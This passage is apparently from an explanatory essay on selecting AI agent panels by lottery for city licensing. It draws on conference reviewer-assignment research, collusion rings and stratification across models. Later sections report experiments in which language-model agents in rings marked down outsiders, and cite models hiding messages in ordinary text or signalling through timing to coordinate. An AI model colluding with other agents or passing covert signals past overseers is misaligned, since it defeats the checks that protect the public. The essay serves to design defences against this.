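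A permit to tip chemicals into a quarry above the city's drinking water is different, because one captured panel is enough to do the harm. Payments can have the same problem. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts ordinary web services, where most mistakes are easy to correct, with public blockchains, where nobody can reverse a transaction once it is final. For decisions like these, drawing a fresh panel of five each time makes failure almost certain over time.

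The fixed panel of five looks much safer, at 4.6 per cent, but that figure applies only if the firm does all its tampering before the draw. It is better to keep drawing fresh panels and make them harder to capture. If the city draws 13 agents and requires nine votes, eight compromised agents can never approve anything by themselves. They could still block a permit on the 5.7 per cent of panels that include at least five of them, but that would not help a firm that wants its permit granted. The rule also allows for some error in the city's estimate of how many agents are compromised. If the firm had really compromised 12, it could force a decision on about 0.04 per cent of panels, which gives it a roughly 4 per cent chance of forcing at least one in 100 decisions.

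The city could also have all 40 agents vote. This costs far less than asking 40 people, and eight compromised agents would fall far short of a majority. A full vote is probably better than any lottery for a handful of irreversible decisions a year. The lottery is useful for the thousands of routine decisions that don't justify having all 40 agents read the full file.

Drawing a new panel each time also gives the firm a reason to refile a rejected application, as random assignment did with the five officers. After 15 attempts, the firm has an even chance of having drawn at least one captured panel, so a rejected application should go back to the same panel unless something important in it has changed.

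### Keeping skilled agents in the draw

A lottery also leaves out whatever the unselected voters know, as Strnad (2025) points out in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, a study of organisations that govern themselves by online voting. If each of the 40 agents is independently right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 68 per cent of the time with five voters, 77 per cent with 13, and about 90 per cent with 39.

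Strnad agrees that drawing a fresh sample for every step, as Algorand does, leaves nobody worth targeting for a bribe. But he thinks Algorand's success may not carry over to other organisations. Algorand's members repeat the same check and have strong financial reasons to do it properly, whereas most governance decisions are new. Licensing falls in between, since the applications differ but the criteria stay the same.

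Computer science conferences have found a way to keep some of the skill when selecting by lot. They use software to assign thousands of papers to reviewers. It scores how well each reviewer suits each paper, then looks for the assignment with the highest total score. The scores draw on reviewers' publications and on their bids, which are the papers they say they would like to review. Some groups of authors, known as collusion rings, have used bids to get assigned one another's papers and praise them. Other reviewers bid for papers they want rejected.

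Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, added a limited amount of chance. Their method works like this:

1. The organisers score every pair of reviewer and paper as usual.
2. They set a cap, such as 50 per cent, on the chance that any reviewer gets any particular paper.
3. A program finds the set of probabilities with the highest expected total score. Every paper must still get its full number of reviewers, nobody may get too many papers, and no pair may exceed the cap.
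4. The program draws one actual assignment in which every pair has exactly the chance that step 3 gave it.

In the last step, the program shifts probability around closed loops of reviewers and papers until every pair is either certain or impossible. Drawing each pair separately would leave some papers with five reviewers and others with none. With two reviewers, two papers and a 50 per cent chance for each pair, there is one loop, and a single coin toss decides whether the first reviewer gets the first paper and the second gets the second, or they swap.

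Suppose a proposal in the city needs one reviewer, and the four most suitable agents score 90, 80, 70 and 60. Without a cap on each agent's chance of selection, the first agent always gets the job. A cap of 50 per cent gives the first two an equal chance, for an average score of 85. A cap of 25 per cent gives all four an equal chance, and the average falls to 75. A compromised agent that fakes a score of 100 gets the proposal only half the time under the first cap and a quarter of the time under the second.

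Jecmen and colleagues tested a cap on each reviewer's chance of being assigned any given paper, using 2018 data from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. A cap of 50 per cent kept 90.8 per cent of the best possible total score. They also simulated a dishonest reviewer who bid for one paper and against all the others. Under the usual method, the eighth most suitable reviewer for a paper never got it without bidding but always got it with a dishonest bid. Such a bid gave even the hundredth most suitable reviewer a better than one in four chance. With the cap, no reviewer's chance rose above one half.

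The method can also keep associated reviewers apart, which matters a good deal for AI agents. Jecmen and colleagues sorted the ICLR reviewers into groups of 15, as if each group worked at one institution, and barred members of the same group from reviewing the same paper. The total score was no lower than with the cap alone. Even when they divided the reviewers into only three large groups, the score was 99.1 per cent of what the cap alone allowed. The groups must not overlap, however, and there is probably no efficient method for setting separate limits on arbitrary pairs of reviewers.

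### What conferences found when they used it

The conference platform OpenReview has offered the capped lottery since 2021. A workshop on data privacy used it that year with a cap of 50 per cent. The 2022 conference of AAAI, a large association for AI research, used it with a cap of 52 per cent to assign 8,450 papers to 3,145 senior reviewers.

Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, used the randomness to estimate how much it had reduced reviewers' expertise. Because the lottery sometimes chose the second or third most suitable reviewer, they could compare how expert different kinds of reviewers said they were on the papers they received. A draw without a cap would have made little difference at the workshop and would have produced reviewers with slightly more expertise at AAAI. The loss in real expertise therefore seems to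 be smaller than the loss in matching scores, perhaps because the scores are only a rough guide to expertise. Reviewers' ratings of their own expertise are also a rough guide to the quality of their reviews.

Nobody knows how much cheating the cap prevented because, according to Jecmen and colleagues, measuring this at a real conference would require knowing which reviewers were cheating. They also do not address reviewers who make a deal after receiving each other's papers, and the city would face the same gap.

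A single cap on the probability of each reviewer–paper pair can leave assignments more predictable than they need to be, with no gain in match quality. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three equally suitable reviewers for three papers. Giving every pair a one-third chance is the least predictable choice. But under a 50 per cent cap, an assignment with only two possible reviewers for each paper scores just as well, and in practice the program tends to return it. Xu and colleagues make each extra bit of probability count for less than the one before. If a probability x counts as x − x²/2, three chances of one third total 0.83 and two chances of one half total only 0.75, so the program spreads the probability across all three reviewers. AAAI adopted a method built on this idea for its 2026 conference,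 partly because of manipulated bids.

*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), a model of collusion between strangers, draws reviewers paper by paper with a cap of 35 per cent. It notes that the cap holds only approximately, because the program has to adjust the odds when reviewers run out of places. An institution that wants a firm limit should use an exact method such as the loops. The scores may also be unsafe. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* shows that dishonest authors and reviewers can manipulate the part of the score that compares their writing, even without bids. The city should score its agents on tests they have not seen, not on descriptions that they or their suppliers have written.

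### Why a small pool is hard to protect

The cap limits one reviewer's chance of getting one paper, but not a group's. If a licence proposal needs three reviewers and the cap is 50 per cent, six compromised agents that all fake top scores can fill all three seats every time. To hold the eight compromised agents to an average of less than one seat, the city would need a cap below 12.5 per cent. At least 25 of its 40 agents would then need to have a chance at the three seats, and most of the advantage of choosing by competence would be lost.

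Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, give a simple measure of the danger. With R reviewers per proposal, m allies of the proposer and A agents in the pool, the average number of allies among the reviewers under a plain random draw is

E = R × m ÷ (A − 1)

and the chance of meeting at least one ally is never higher than E. A compromised proposer in the city has seven allies among the other 39 agents, so E is 3 × 7 ÷ 39, or 0.54, and the exact chance is 46 per cent. If the city had 400 agents and the firm had still compromised only eight, the chance would be about 5 per cent.

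In simulations matched to public figures from two large conferences, a ring of 20 among 10,000 reviewers got only 0.24 per cent of its papers accepted through collusion when reviewers were assigned at random. When reviewers could request particular papers and the organisers granted 30 per cent of the ring's requests, it succeeded with 71 per cent of its papers. A larger pool gave no protection, because the chance of meeting an ally is then at least 1 − (1 − π)ᵐ, where π is the share of requests granted, and this bound does not depend on the size of the pool.

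The city should let agents declare conflicts of interest but never let them ask for files. The simulated reviewers were simple programs that always picked the option with the best expected result, so the percentages are only a guide to what people or language models would do. The formulas, however, depend only on how the draw works.

Dropping the highest and lowest reviewer scores before averaging the rest also weakens a ring. In pools of 50, it removed 31 per cent of the ring's advantage. Using fewer reviewers makes it easier for a ring to succeed. When the organisers granted 30 per cent of requests, cutting the reviewers from four to two raised a five-member ring's success rate from 30 to 46 per cent.

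The city should also not make an agent's place in the pool depend on how often other agents have approved its work. Conferences have begun to accept as reviewers only people whose papers they have accepted. In the simulation, this rule favoured established members once sabotage was possible, because only they could mark down their rivals.

### Copies that fail together

All these figures are based on the assumption that each agent is a separate risk, but agents that run on the same model tend to fail together. An instruction that fools one will probably fool the others, and a fault from training will be present in all of them. If all 40 agents are copies of one model, the firm has compromised either almost none of them or almost all, and neither a larger panel nor a fresh draw changes the odds that the panel is compromised.

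The same is true of honest mistakes. A majority vote among forty independent agents that are each right 60 per cent of the time is right much more often than that, but if the agents are copies that make the same errors, the vote is still right only 60 per cent of the time.

The city can use agents built on different models and use stratified selection to spread each panel across those models. Suppose it runs eight agents on each of five models and draws a panel of five. The table compares a plain draw with one that takes one agent from each model.

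| Models the firm has compromised | Plain draw: chance of capture | One agent from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.6% | 0 |
| 2 of 5 | 31% | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 69% | 100% |

The spread panel is safe until a majority of the models fail, and then it fails every time. It does not help against a firm that tampers with agents one at a time. If the eight compromised agents are scattered over the five models, the chance of capture is about 5.5 per cent, slightly higher than for the plain draw. The spread panel still seems better, because copies of one model are so likely to fail together. But the models must really be different, and those from separate companies may share training data and therefore some faults. For an irreversible decision, the city should probably require a human signature too, because a person is unlikely to fail in the same way as any of the models.

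### Agents that nobody vouches for

The Athenian juror who collected extra tickets had to get them made, whereas copying an AI agent costs almost nothing. If the firm can add 40 agents to the city's pool, it will have 48 of the 80, and its chance of controlling a panel of five will rise from 4.6 to 69 per cent. A larger panel would increase that chance further.

Algorand guards against false identities by weighting the draw by money, which would be a strange way to choose licensing officers. The city could instead admit an agent only if a named person has set it up and is responsible for it, and close the register before any proposal arrives. If outside suppliers provide the agents, the city could draw a supplier first and then one of its agents. A firm would then gain nothing by adding a thousand copies under one name, although it could still set up several companies, as contractors did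 in Bangladesh.

False identities also weaken punishment. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that a developer whose agent is banned can change the model slightly and bring it back under a new name. There is no agreed standard for how much a model must change before it counts as a new one. In Brazil, random audits probably worked mostly through fear of the law. But an AI agent has no pension to lose and cannot go to prison, so an audit in the city would work mainly by finding and removing compromised agents. The person responsible for the agent would have to pay any fine.

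### Coordination without a bribe

Programs can start to work together without anyone making an offer, which is what leaves a trail in human bribery. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment from 2020 in which simple pricing programs learned, over many rounds, to keep their prices above the competitive level, although they never exchanged a message and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. Agents built on the same model may also make the same choice simply because they are alike. Drawing a panel at the last minute does nothing to prevent this, since the agents need no time to arrange anything.

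Using copies of one model as agents makes cheating hard to prove. The researchers at Toamasina caught the inspectors because the inspectors met certain brokers more often than chance could explain. Two copies of one model would be expected to agree nearly all the time, so frequent agreement is poor evidence of interference.

Li and colleagues tested whether belonging to a group is enough to change how language models behave. They ran conferences with 50 agents, each both an author and a reviewer, and placed ten of them in two rings of five. In each decision the agent could mark a rival's paper down, and ring members could give an ally's paper the top score. Among agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, ring members marked outsiders down in 75 per cent of their chances, compared with 12 per cent for other agents. For Qwen3.7-Flash, a model from another family, the figures were 30 and 13 per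 cent.

Ring members with a shared goal of success have a reason to mark down outsiders, so the researchers then told each member to pursue only its own papers' success. The gap shrank, but DeepSeek's ring members still marked outsiders down 39 per cent of the time and Qwen's 26 per cent, compared with 12 and 15 per cent for the others. Simple programs with the same selfish goal showed no such gap, which suggests that the language models were reacting to membership itself.

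The instructions listed sabotage and favouritism among the options, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would think of them unprompted. It also tested only two fairly small models on one kind of task. Even so, it suggests an easy precaution for the city, which is to avoid sorting its agents into standing teams that judge one another's work.

### When the panel can talk

A judge can isolate a jury by sending it to a hotel and taking away the telephones. To isolate a panel of agents, designers can start a clean copy of each member, give it the case file, and cut off every way of reaching the others. This ought to be easier than guarding people, but the designers may overlook a way for the agents to communicate. Idowu and colleagues list shared memory and lasting chat channels among the features that make collusion easier.

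If the agents on a panel share a channel, a compromised one might pass its instructions on to the honest ones. In the city's pool, a panel of five has a 69 per cent chance of containing at least one compromised agent. If one such agent could turn the other four, the chance of capture would rise from 4.6 to 69 per cent. For a panel of 13, it would be 97 per cent. Larger panels are therefore safer only if the members vote separately.

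The city should collect each vote before any discussion and allow only a yes or a no at that stage. Free text gives agents more ways to signal one another. Idowu and colleagues cite research in which language models hid messages inside ordinary-looking sentences, and they warn that agents might also signal through the timing or order of their actions. The drawback is that panel members who cannot talk can't correct one another's mistakes.

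### What experiments have tested

Idowu and colleagues list many ways to keep agents from colluding, most of them adapted from competition law and procurement. They propose shuffling agents between groups, rotating model versions, using different models, hiding agents' identities from one another, auditing at random, and rewarding agents that report collusion. They ran no tests of their own, and the support for these ideas varies:

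| Safeguard | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|
| Random assignment from a large pool | Simulations with simple programs, where it diluted rings (Li and colleagues) |
| Capped random assignment | Real conferences with human reviewers; the cost is known and the protection isn't |
| A mix of models | An experiment from 2025 in which more agents and more varied ones colluded less, according to Idowu and colleagues |
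| Penalties for collusion | A simulation of pricing programs, in which a large enough penalty during learning almost ended collusion |
| Rotating versions, changing names, rewarding informers | Mainly proposals so far for agents built on language models |

The result on mixed models is the most directly useful because it concerns language models and a choice the city could make now. Shuffling has less support than its popularity suggests, because Li and colleagues varied the size of the pool only for their simple programs and did not compare a fixed panel of language-model agents with newly drawn panels.

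One simulation tested what happens when agents may choose their own allies. In groups of 100 simple programs, the total quality of accepted papers fell by 35 per cent if there was no limit on the number of allies, and by 0.6 per cent if each program could have at most five. Without the limit, quality did not recover even though the simulated organisers flagged about 324 suspicious pairs in each run. This is weak support for frequent shuffling, which is one way to keep agents from building up allies.

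Collusion can also do little damage overall and still matter a great deal in one case. *CABAL* (Li and colleagues, 2026), another simulation, uses reviewers driven by language models and follows dishonest bids through the assignment to the final scores. It found only modest effects on the conference as a whole. A conference might accept a few undeserved papers among thousands, but a city cannot tolerate collusion over the quarry licence in the same way.

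The city could test its arrangement by planting eight compromised agents in a trial system, submitting 1,000 harmful applications and drawing a fresh panel of five for each. A court could not run such a test because it may not bribe real jurors. The formula predicts about 46 captured panels. If the panels approve many more applications than that, but approve few of the same applications when no agent is compromised, the planted agents are influencing the others in some way the formula doesn't account for. The city could then cut off one channel at a time, or change the mix of models, and run the trial again.
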